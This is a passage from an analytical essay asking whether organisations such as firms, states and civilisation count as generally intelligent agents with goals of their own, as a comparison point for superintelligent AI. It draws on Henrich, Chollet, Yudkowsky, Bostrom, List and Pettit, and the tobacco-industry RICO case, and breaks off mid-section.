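| Type of task | What sets the group's potential | Example | Ten people compared with one |
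|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Shovelling snow | Up to ten times as much snow |
| Compensatory | The average of all judgements | Estimating a weight | More accurate if the errors differ |
| Disjunctive | The best member | Solving a riddle | If each has a 20% chance, there is an 89% chance that someone solves it |
| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Climbing a cliff on one rope | If each has a 95% chance of not slipping, there is only a 60% chance that nobody slips |

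Adding people to an additive task always raises the group's potential, but it also increases the losses. For example, people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. On a conjunctive task, adding people makes failure more likely, as when a large company depends on every employee to keep a password secret.

Choosing a chess move is mostly disjunctive, since the World needed only one person to find the best move. But it also needed the other voters to recognise that move. Anyone can see that the answer to a riddle fits once they hear it, but a brilliant chess move and a blunder can look alike to an amateur, so a group can choose the wrong move even when one of its members knows the right one.

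Steiner's types apply to tasks that people do not divide up. Many large projects are *parallel tasks*, whose parts people can work on at the same time. Ten thousand people can write an encyclopedia that none of them could finish alone in a lifetime. In a *serial task*, each step depends on the one before, as in some long proofs, so adding workers saves little time.

There is some evidence that groups gain more as tasks become more complex. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) gave individuals and groups problems such as assigning students to rooms under a list of constraints. The researchers measured complexity by the number of parts in a problem and the connections between them. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the experiment, groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on complex problems, but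 not on simple ones.

This result favours groups more than the 79-group experiment did, but it is partly about speed. Three people who finish in ten minutes have used half an hour of human work. Speed still matters to someone who worries about what a powerful organisation could do, since a faster rival can win without deeper ideas. But the result is weaker evidence that groups can have thoughts no individual could.

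### Knowledge built up over generations

The strongest case for groups comes from culture, which develops over a much longer time than any laboratory experiment. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance more to culture than to individual cleverness. People copy useful practices from one another, occasionally improve them, and pass them on. After many generations, the result can be better than anything one person could have invented, sometimes without anyone understanding why it works.

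Henrich supports this with the fate of explorers who had to survive without the local culture. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper's Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, ate a fern called nardoo, and the explorers gathered and ground it too. But the explorers did not know the full preparation method, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills grew weaker even as they ate, and died, probably in part because the nardoo poisoned them. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

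The explorers were no less intelligent than the people around them, but they lacked a recipe and had only a few weeks to discover what the Yandruwandha had learned over centuries. The purpose of several steps in the preparation is also hard to guess, so a clever newcomer might skip an essential one.

Henrich gives a thought experiment to show why contact between people can matter more than their brains. Imagine a population of Geniuses, each of whom has a 10% chance of working out a certain invention alone, and a population of Butterflies, each of whom has a 0.1% chance. Each Genius has one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. If a friend has the invention, a learner picks it up half the time. Once the spread of the invention settles down, the share of people who have it satisfies

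$$x = 1 - (1-p)\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)^{n}$$

- $x$ is the share of the population that has the invention.
- $p$ is a person's chance of inventing it alone.
- $n$ is the number of friends.
- $x/2$ is the chance of learning it from any one friend, who must have it and pass it on successfully.

A person goes without the invention only if they neither think of it nor learn it from any friend. According to the equation, 18% of Geniuses end up with the invention, compared with 99.9% of Butterflies, even though each Butterfly is a hundred times less inventive.

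The numbers are invented, and the model favours the Butterflies by assuming that less clever people learn from a friend as easily as cleverer ones do. It also concerns an invention that even a Butterfly could eventually make. If $p$ were zero for the Butterflies, they could never start, however many friends they had. Still, the model shows that a population can have far more knowledge than its members' inventiveness would suggest.

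In history, the effect of population size is hard to separate from other factors. Henrich has argued that Aboriginal Tasmanians lost some complex skills, such as making bone tools, after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland and left them with too few people to learn from. Other anthropologists think the island's environment better explains the Tasmanians' simpler tools.

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the effect of group size in the laboratory. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), they taught people to make two objects in a computer game, a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. The players worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could learn from one another's designs. The larger groups lost less of the original knowledge, improved the designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills.

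Part of this advantage follows from probability. If each player has a 10% chance of copying a difficult design correctly, there is a 19% chance that at least one player in a group of two will do so, and an 81% chance in a group of sixteen. In Steiner's terms, remembering is a disjunctive task, provided that the others can tell whose copy is best. The game made the best copy fairly easy to identify by scoring the designs.

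Larger groups may not help when they make it harder for people to choose what to copy. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Nicolas Fay and colleagues had 543 people make paper planes. Participants could examine planes by one, two or four people from the previous "generation". The planes flew farther over the generations only when participants could learn from just one person, and even then they improved no more than those of people who practised alone. Fay and colleagues suggest that several designs at once may have been too much to remember.

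Laboratory experiments cover a few generations at most and use objects that a single person can master. They can show how knowledge survives or disappears in a group, but not how people got from stone tools to vaccines. The historical record is much better evidence of how far knowledge can accumulate. People developed modern medicine over many generations, and no individual, however gifted, could rediscover it from nothing in one lifetime.

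### Is civilisation the real problem solver?

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), Chollet used this point against Good's argument that a machine smarter than people could quickly design ever smarter machines. He argued that a brain by itself can do little. Human brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, but people can now do far more because they inherit language, writing, mathematics and computers. On this view, most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation.

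Chollet concludes that no single person could design a mind more intelligent than their own, so there is no reason to expect a single, slightly more intelligent machine to design one more intelligent than itself. He thinks civilisation might design such a mind, because it combines the work of billions of people over many generations, but it has long been improving its own tools without an intelligence explosion. Science uses far more people and money than it did a century ago, yet Chollet thinks it advances at a roughly steady rate, because each new discovery is harder to make and researchers find it harder to keep up with one another.

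Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He agreed that people depend on what others have learned, but denied that this makes the individual brain unimportant. Chimpanzees have brains fairly similar to ours and have had just as long to build a civilisation. Yet a chimpanzee raised in a human home, among books and tools, does not learn physics. He argued that the difference between the brains allows humans, but not chimpanzees, to create and use a culture.

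Yudkowsky also questioned how much we can infer from the steady growth of civilisation about a machine that improves itself. Throughout recorded history, people have improved their tools and institutions while their brains stayed the same, whereas such a machine would redesign its own way of thinking.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that culture depends on what individual brains can do, but not that a mind somewhat better than ours would have a similar advantage over us. If Henrich is right, much of the human advantage over other apes comes from an unusual talent for learning from one another rather than from solving problems on our own. To gain a similar advantage over us, a machine would then need to be better at accumulating knowledge, not only at reasoning.

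Machines have some advantages in acquiring and passing on knowledge. People spend twenty years learning a small part of their civilisation's knowledge, and most of what they learned is lost when they die. A computer program can train on much of the written record, and anyone who has the file can make an exact copy of what it has learned. So even if Chollet is right that isolated minds achieve little, a new AI system begins with access to the civilisation that made people powerful.

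DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, announced a few weeks before the exchange, shows that a machine can sometimes do without this inheritance. It began with only the rules, and none of the knowledge that Go players had built up in well over two thousand years, and played millions of games against itself. Within three days it could win 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

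But Go is unusually well suited to a machine learning alone. The rules are exact, a computer can play a game very quickly, and the winner is always clear. A machine working on a cure for a disease would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, and it would need laboratories that other people had built. Chollet's argument is strongest for problems like this, where progress depends on slow real-world testing. It is much weaker for mathematics, programming and other work in which a machine can check its own answers. AI research involves both kinds of work.

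## Are organisations generally intelligent?

Unlike civilisation as a whole, a company or a state has central leadership and a plan, and it can act as a unit, so it is a better candidate for a single intelligent agent. It is less clear how broad an organisation's abilities are, or whether they belong to the organisation itself or only to the people in it.

### Benthall's case and Muehlhauser's reply

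In 2012 Sebastian Benthall argued in a blog post that the world is already full of organisations with more than human intelligence. He counted an organisation's computers as part of it, along with its people. Economists routinely describe firms as having preferences, and firms are very good at bringing about the outcomes they prefer. They hire analysts and use software to choose between options. Benthall gave the example of a pharmacy chain that uses loyalty card records to set prices and stock its shelves, drawing on far more information than any shopkeeper could handle. He added that many organisations increase their own intelligence, since a firm that can raise money can buy more computers and pay for AI research.

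Benthall had already put the idea to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser said that by superhuman intelligence he meant an agent at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals, including persuading others and composing music. He said organisations beat individuals at some things, such as digging oil wells, but an organisation that beat even the median person at everything would be strange. He also thought that organisations share the limits of their members, whose brains must fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replied that many organisations own warehouses full of computers.

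Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon used "intelligence" to mean efficient cross-domain optimisation, which is the ability to steer events towards one's goals in many fields without using much time, money or labour. Companies may fall short on efficiency as well as breadth. The physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows, based on data from more than 23,000 publicly traded companies.

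Profit is a crude measure of intelligence, and an inefficient company can still be powerful. A firm that makes $50,000 in profit from each of its 100 employees earns $5 million. A firm that makes only $20,000 from each of its 10,000 employees earns $200 million, so it has forty times as much to spend.

Benthall argued that people should judge an agent's breadth only by the skills its goals require, so an oil company's inability to write a symphony doesn't count against it. One critic objected that Deep Blue would then count as generally intelligent, because it played chess superbly and had no other goal. Benthall answered that maintaining skills takes resources, so a sensible agent gives up those it doesn't need. He suggested that a self-modifying AI with narrow goals might discard most of its abilities for this reason, and asked whether it would then stop being a problem.

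The critic replied that the ability to acquire skills matters more than the skills an agent already has. Humans evolved in a world without flutes and can still learn to play one, while Deep Blue could never learn anything except chess. Benthall accepted the comparison and said that organisations could also acquire skills, since a company that needs a flute player can hire one.

### Does hiring a skill count as having it?

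Legg and Hutter's definition supports Benthall here, because it measures an agent's intelligence by its results, regardless of how it gets them. A company that can obtain good flute playing whenever it needs it therefore does as well as a company of flautists. But the same reasoning applies to rich individuals. A lottery winner can hire a tax lawyer, a surgeon and a string quartet, and nobody would say that winning had made them more intelligent. If being able to pay for a skill counts as having it, a comparison between firms and people mostly measures their budgets.

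Firms usually do more than pay for skilled work, though. A supermarket chain that opens pharmacies, for example, has to find qualified people, tell good applicants from bad ones, and fit the pharmacists' work in with its warehouses and tills. If it does this well, the pharmacies will run to the same standard after the first pharmacists have left. The skill then doesn't depend on any particular employee, so it seems fair to credit the chain with it. If the chain had only rented floor space to an independent pharmacist, the skill would still be the pharmacist's.

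Even a firm that hires well can hire only the skills that somebody already has. It also has to recognise what it needs, and a board that knows nothing about software may choose the most confident programmer over the best one. Recruitment takes weeks or months, which is too slow in an emergency. A firm can overcome some of these limits by training its staff or paying for research, but then it is the employees who learn.

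Companies have a mixed record of adapting to change. Nintendo began by making playing cards in 1889 and now makes video games, and Nokia began as a pulp mill. These firms are well known partly because they are unusual. The average modern corporation lasts 40 to 50 years, and even famous airlines like Pan Am have vanished. This suggests that most companies are good at a fairly narrow range of things, although a company can also disappear in a takeover while its staff and expertise carry on under another name.

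States are better examples of breadth. A large state runs courts, schools, hospitals, an army and a weather service. When a new virus appears, it can set up testing centres within weeks, although it had none before and perhaps no plan for them. Muehlhauser's point about the median person is much weaker against a state than against an oil company.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind or system could far surpass human beings. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarises them as follows.

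- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. It is especially good at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, much as human thought is beyond other animals. It need not be faster than people at the things they can do.

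Organisations come closest to the collective form. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, points out that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of people could program an operating system in one minute, so a corporation does not have superhuman speed.

AISafety.info also doubts that corporations have superhuman quality. It suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, and Einstein had help. He used geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed about sixty years earlier, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics. The example is still reasonable, because thousands of other physicists could have read Riemann and did not find the theory.

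No present organisation is a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives that definition, which requires a system to vastly outstrip every current cognitive system, including existing companies and states, across many very general domains. Bostrom accepts that this standard moves with time, and writes that humanity's present collective intelligence might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the last ice age. A moving standard is a problem for anyone who expects something special to happen once a system reaches a certain level of ability. If that level is what matters, an organisation that reaches it should have the same effect as a machine that does.

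Bostrom also distinguishes between a system's *direct reach*, which is what it can do itself, and its *indirect reach*, which is what it can do by first creating something else. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the other two. In this indirect sense, a company with an AI laboratory might be capable of anything its future machines could do. Hiring also extends an organisation's reach indirectly, and is much faster than inventing a new kind of mind.

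### Aircraft, Go and corporate strategy

The comparison so far has treated intelligence as one thing, which hides large differences between tasks. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site that covers AI safety, considers each ability separately. It finds corporations far superior to individuals at mental work that many people can do in parallel. For instance, Boeing can probably design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone.

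Much of this advantage comes from specialisation. One engineer knows about wings, another about engines and another about electronics. Nobody could master all these fields to the same depth, but no part of the aircraft requires more than ordinary human expertise. In that respect a company's intelligence is superhuman in breadth but not in depth.

An organisation's breadth is little help at Go. Arbital describes a hypothetical company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010, when computers could not yet beat the best professionals. The company could choose its strongest player, but it would probably not play much better than that person, so it would lose to the world champion. It could hire the champion, as Benthall suggests, but then it would play no better than the champion could alone.

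A company could also ask everyone for ideas and use the best one. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds score between 85 and 115. The table gives the average score of the best idea in groups of different sizes.

| People who suggest an idea | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
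| 10,000 | 158 |

A group of 1,000 would nearly always have a better idea than a typical individual. But each tenfold increase in size adds less than the one before, and the last 9,000 people add only about 9 points. The calculation also overstates the company's advantage, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent and that managers always recognise the best one.

Experts, like the amateurs who voted on moves against Kasparov, can fail to recognise an exceptionally good idea. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol was so unusual that a professional commentator thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win. If someone in a company of expert Go players had suggested the same move, the others would probably have rejected it. Recognising good ideas matters less when they are easy to test. A programmer can run new code to see if it works,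 but testing a doubtful rocket design may mean destroying a rocket.

Arbital considers corporate strategy more like Go than like aircraft design. It says companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their own chief executive. It gives no measurements, but points out that a company's share price often falls after the company does something foolish. An individual can rarely spot an error in the price, because thousands of traders have a financial reason to correct it, but outsiders can much more often see a better course than the one the company has taken. The price falls are only rough evidence of bad decisions, since some must come from bad news that the managers could not have avoided.

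Companies inherit many abilities from the people in them. They can plan, understand how the wider world works, and predict people well enough to deceive them. These abilities are close to what Carlsmith calls agentic planning and strategic awareness. Many companies also outperform the best individuals at engineering and scientific research, which can bring power. So even a large technology company that is mediocre at strategy would seem to meet his definition of a system whose pursuit of power is worth taking seriously, except that it isn't AI.

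### Why more people do not think faster

A thousand people can get through a pile of work much faster than one person can, but none of them can think any faster. In engineering terms, organisations have high *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, but also high *latency*, the time it takes to deal with any one item. Similarly, sending a box of hard disks by post gives high throughput, since the box may hold an enormous amount of data, but the first file takes days to arrive.

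*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who steals chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react at once, but this shows only how fast an individual can act. If Target is cleverer than an individual about shoplifting, that is because of the procedures and incentives that put an employee in the right place, which people may have spent months or years working out. An unforeseen problem would get either a quick answer from one person or a slow answer from the company.

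The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a law that describes how much time extra workers can save.

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

- $S$ is the number of times faster that the workers finish the job than one worker would.
- $s$ is the share of the job that is serial, meaning that its steps must happen in order.
- $N$ is the number of workers who divide up the rest.

If 20% of a job is serial and 1,000 people work on it, the speedup is $S = 1/(0.2 + 0.8/1{,}000) \approx 4.98$, so they finish only about five times faster than one person would. A job that would take one person 100 days would take them about 20 days, nearly all of it spent on the serial part.

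| Workers | Days for the serial part | Days for the rest | Total days | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.08 | 20.08 | 4.98 |

Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves less than a day. A single worker who did everything ten times as fast would finish in 10 days, about half the time that 1,000 ordinary workers need. So a fast machine could be a different kind of competitor from a large company, even if each of its thoughts were no better than a person's.

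The law leaves out the time people spend explaining things to one another, so real organisations do worse than the figures in the table. A group of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible pairs, and most companies use layers of managers to avoid that many conversations. Speech is also slow, carrying some tens of bits per second, while each eye sends the brain around ten million. A company therefore can't combine its employees' brains into one large brain, and it may be unable to solve a problem that requires someone to keep all the details in mind at once.

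Organisations can sometimes reduce the serial share by doing steps at the same time. In 2020, several companies began manufacturing COVID-19 vaccines before they knew whether the trials would succeed, risking wasting a great deal of money to save months. But they still had to wait to see who fell ill in the trials, and even a much faster thinker would have had to wait too.

### Can an organisation make itself more intelligent?

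Benthall's claim that organisations improve their own thinking is true in a modest sense. He described software companies that write their own bug-tracking software. A better tracker saves the programmers time, and they can use some of it to improve the tracker further.

Amdahl's reasoning limits these gains as well. Suppose the programmers spend 30% of their time recording and looking up faults, and 70% thinking and talking about the code. A tracker that took no time to use would cut 100 hours of work to 70, raising output by 43%. After that, the company could improve only by speeding up the thinking, which takes place in brains it cannot redesign.

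Arbital makes a similar point about corporations in general. Their intelligence comes almost entirely from people, so managers cannot rewrite most of the basic processes behind it, and adding rules to improve matters tends to create bureaucracy. Arbital also doubts that companies try very hard to improve. A prediction market lets employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and the resulting odds combine what they all know. Extremely few companies have set one up, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. A more innocent explanation may be that these markets work well only if many people take part and the company puts up money for them to win.

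A sceptic could cite this slow progress against Good's argument, much as Chollet cited the steady progress of civilisation. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that people's brains stayed the same throughout, and that reply applies to organisations too. They may be superhuman at designing aircraft without being superhuman at designing better minds. If organisations learned to build machines that did the thinking, that limit would no longer prevent an intelligence explosion.

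### Whose intelligence is it?

The staff of one branch of a hamburger chain probably could not work out from scratch how to run a restaurant, but with head office's instructions on ingredients, equipment and cooking times, they can make the same hamburger every day. The branch might replace all of them over a couple of years without customers noticing any difference in the food. The chain has this competence in a way that no current employee does.

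But competence at a familiar task is not general intelligence. The instructions contain solutions that people found earlier, and when a machine breaks in a way the manual does not cover, someone has to work out a new one. Trade unions take advantage of this when they organise a "work-to-rule", in which employees do exactly what their rules require. The work usually slows down, sometimes badly, so some of the organisation's intelligence must lie outside its rules.

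An organisation adds a great deal to what its members can do, including specialisation and a memory that outlasts them, but its ability to deal with something new comes largely from people who already had that ability. Someone might object that human intelligence also depends on parts, and nobody says that a person merely borrows intelligence from neurons. But a single neuron can't plan a holiday or learn the flute. These abilities first appear when neurons work together, whereas employees had them before they joined the company.

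Organisations are therefore generally intelligent if performance is all that counts, and the case is stronger for large states than for most firms. Their generality comes from their human members. This makes little difference to what organisations could do as long as those members keep contributing, but it makes organisations poor evidence that general intelligence can exist without human minds.

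### Organisations as a yardstick for machines

Large organisations also serve in the debate as a standard for machines to beat. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. They chose a group as the standard because a single AI system might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. If researchers compared such a system with one person, they would first have to decide whether it was an individual or a crowd. They can avoid that question by requiring the system to outperform both.

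The group they have in mind is an ideal one. Its organisers could recruit anybody on Earth and arrange the work in whatever way suited the task, even by giving it all to the best individual. A machine would therefore have to beat the world champion to count as superintelligent at Go, and outperform an organisation better than Boeing to count as superintelligent at aircraft design. Real companies can't recruit so freely, seldom put tens of thousands of experts on a single problem, and lose a good deal of effort to poor coordination. A machine could therefore outperform every company in the world and still not meet this standard.

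Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because, with unlimited technology and time, people could solve any problem a superintelligence could solve by first building one and giving it the problem. In Bostrom's terms, the limit excludes the group's indirect reach from the comparison. The group would still be hard to outperform. If it had 30,000 members, its ten years of work would come to 300,000 years of expert labour, and the machine would have to do better in perhaps a single year.

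They also considered defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against this, partly because people who used AI themselves might keep contributing usefully for a long time, which could set the bar very high. They also thought it would wrongly suggest that people had become obsolete, when a system would still need people to use it if it was to produce things they found worthwhile.

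The same paper also describes human intelligence as combining into "superintelligent social and organizational entities", although no existing organisation meets its definition of superintelligence. The phrase makes sense if it compares an organisation with one of its members. On the paper's scale, a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would fall between AGI and superintelligence. A large, well-run state probably falls in that range, producing better results than any expert on work that its people can divide up, but reacting more slowly than almost any expert.

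## Do organisations have goals of their own that depart from human values?

When journalists write that a company wants to buy a rival or that a country wants a port, they may only mean that the people in charge want it. If so, an organisation's goals are always somebody's goals, and organisations are weak evidence that an intelligent system's goals can depart from human values. They are stronger evidence if they have goals of their own that conflict with what people value.

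### Corporations as agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the world with people. A corporation fits the usual textbook definition of an agent because it takes in information, makes plans and spends money to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and reports, but most is in its people's minds and skills. When an employee makes a decision, others check it against the corporation's goals and priorities before anyone acts on it.

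Kuipers thinks that a tiny company is hardly distinct from its founder, but that a large one is an agent in its own right. His example is Apple, which could not have removed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two had been the same agent. He accepts that one could call this office politics, but answers that politics among managers is how a corporation makes decisions, much as competition between neurons determines what a brain does.

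Jobs's removal from Apple shows that he and the company were not the same agent, but not that Apple had a goal that nobody there had. The people who pushed him out presumably wanted him gone, and a tennis club can expel its founder for the same reason. Kuipers argues more convincingly that checks and balances prevent even a founder or chief executive from changing a large corporation's priorities very much. If he is right, a new chief executive with different values would mostly have to pursue the old priorities or leave.

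Companies usually define their goal as increasing shareholder value. Kuipers, unusually, takes this to mean increasing the corporation's own assets, and therefore its power. If many shareholders sold their shares to take their money out, the corporation might not survive, so its managers must persuade them to leave it in. The corporation's goal can therefore conflict with its owners' wishes, though managers who enjoy running a large company may share that goal.

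### How a group can disagree with its members

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a more exact way that a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
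|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant wins. Or it can vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, in which case it holds him liable even though two of the three judges think he is not.

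A group risks contradicting itself if it follows the majority on every question, so it must sometimes overrule the majority to stay consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They prove that it affects every procedure that resembles majority voting in certain ways, so a cleverer way of counting the same votes will not remove it.

A group can even adopt a policy that none of its members supports. In another of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. The first worker doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't afford the loss, so all three oppose the plan. But each condition has two votes in favour, so the company will buy the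 guard if it votes on each condition separately.

Three people in a room would probably notice this and vote again. In a large company, the safety engineers might assess the danger, another department the guard, and the accountants the cost, so nobody would have to say whether they supported the whole plan.

Past decisions can have a similar effect. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier promises imply that it should, even if most members now oppose cuts. A group that wants to look consistent may therefore keep to a position that its present members would not have chosen.

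*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes the larger conclusion that such cases reveal a group mind. It reports an empirical test of the dilemma that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and it concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions. The paper seems right about the judges, since a rule and three sets of votes fully explain the verdict. But someone dealing with the court needs to predict what it will do, and knowing what most of its judges think about liability is not enough for that.

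### A test for collective agents

A group needs some structure before it can have a view. *Collective Wisdom* gives the example of pedestrians in a town centre, who are not an agent because they have no way of forming a joint judgement. Voting or deliberation would let them form one. But a group that has such a procedure will not necessarily act like a single agent with a goal.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose counting a group as a collective agent if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one rational agent with a goal.

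1. Describe the group in detail, including each member's options and aims.
2. Describe it again as a single agent with a single goal.
3. Decide how to translate changes in the first description into changes in the second. For example, a tax on some members might become a lower payoff for the whole group.
4. Change something in the detailed description and work out what the members will do.
5. Make the matching change in the simple description and work out what the single agent will do.
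6. Repeat this for every change that the translation covers. If the results always match, the simple description is a faithful summary, and the group behaves as an agent with that goal.

Identifying an agent's goal requires seeing how it behaves when circumstances change. A shop that cuts its prices may be trying to win customers or only to empty its warehouse, and its prices after the warehouse is empty will help to show which. The goal must also favour some outcomes over others, because any behaviour would suit an agent that was equally content with all of them. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour varies with its circumstances.

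Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whichever action the critic scores highest, and the critic is designed only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part is designed to maximise reward, but they prove that the pair behaves like a single agent that is. A company could work similarly. A sales manager might care only about pleasing the accountant, and the accountant only about forecasting profits correctly, yet together they could act like someone who wanted as much profit as possible.

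Sharing a goal does not always make people a collective agent. Suppose two colleagues get 1 point each if they both keep their old software, 2 points each if they both switch to a new program, and nothing if they choose differently. They want the same outcome, and a single agent in charge of both computers would switch both. But if each colleague expects the other to keep the old software, each does best by keeping it too.

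Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the test on simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. They described each country as an agent with the goal

$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

- $U_c$ is how good the outcome is for country $c$.
- $q_c$ is the amount that the country pollutes.
- $Q$ is the total pollution from all the countries.
- $A_c$ is the benefit that the country gets from activities that pollute.
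- $B_c$ is how quickly this benefit shrinks as the country does more of them.
- $D_c$ is how badly the total pollution harms the country.

For example, two countries that each have $A = 4$, $B = 1$ and $D = 0.5$ will both pollute 1 unit if each chooses the best level for itself, given what the other does. If a tax then lowers $A$ to 2 in the first country, its pollution will fall to 0.25 units. The second country's will rise to 1.25, because an extra unit of pollution does less harm when the total is lower. If the countries are collective agents with these goals, their citizens' votes should produce the same changes.

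The simulation had five countries and 1,000 citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues altered the citizens' preferences, predicted the resulting pollution by treating each country as an agent, and compared their errors with those of a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

| How each country decides | Change in prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| It chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens, and payments give them a reason to report their preferences honestly | 95.0% lower |
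| It adopts the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| It lets one citizen, picked at random, decide | 9.3% higher |

The citizens were the same in every case, so whether a country behaved like an agent depended on how it made decisions. The first result is unsurprising, because adding up citizens' preferences of this form gives a country a goal of the same form. The simulation was also deliberately simple. Applying the test to a real company would require building a detailed model of its staff, which would be very hard.

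Passing the test does not show that a group's goals are bad for anyone. Under the first procedure, each country does what is best for its citizens as a whole, but the two countries in the example would both be better off if each polluted two-thirds of a unit instead of one. A collective agent can therefore serve its members and still harm people outside it.

### What the tobacco companies knew

The American tobacco industry is one of the best-documented cases of organisations harming outsiders. In 1999 the United States government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under RICO, a law against organised crime that also allows civil lawsuits. The trial took nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to deceive smokers, and in 2009 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of her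 decision. Its opinion, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, summarises the evidence.

The deception began in 1953, when the presidents of five companies, including Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds, met to plan a response to public fears about smoking and hired a public relations firm. They agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as safer than the others'. The firm's memorandum did not name cancer, and ruled out any claim that a brand was "less likely to cause you-know-what". In January 1954 the manufacturers published a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country, stating that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. The industry maintained for more than forty years that this was an "open question".

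From the 1950s onwards, tobacco companies' own research made them increasingly aware that smoking caused disease, and their internal documents treated this as a fact. They also studied how nicotine acts on the body and designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction, while publicly denying that nicotine was addictive. By the early 1970s they knew that smokers of "low tar" brands make up for the missing nicotine by inhaling more deeply, taking more puffs or covering the ventilation holes with their fingers, but they still marketed these brands to smokers worried about their health.

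Executives from the manufacturers sat on the boards of the two trade organisations, which issued misleading press releases and paid for research that would produce favourable results and friendly witnesses. When evidence about secondhand smoke appeared, the manufacturers set up another research centre that looked independent. Some employees and lawyers destroyed documents or concealed research.

The companies had strong incentives to do all this. Admitting the danger would have driven away customers and helped smokers to sue them. The documents also show that they believed public opinion about secondhand smoke could decide whether the industry survived. The agreement not to compete on safety removed the temptation to advertise slightly safer cigarettes. Such advertisements could have won a company customers, but they would also have reminded people that cigarettes were dangerous.

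Kessler found that the government had not proved its accusation that the companies deliberately avoided feasible designs for less harmful cigarettes. She also found that one manufacturer, Liggett, had left the conspiracy. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, restricted its advertising and helped the authorities in their cases against the other companies.

### Three explanations

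One possible explanation is that the companies had a goal that none of their members held. This could happen if the people who knew the facts were not the people who acted on them. For example, a company could deceive the public without any employee lying if a chemist knew that nicotine is addictive but never spoke to the press, and a press officer who had never met the chemist sincerely denied it.

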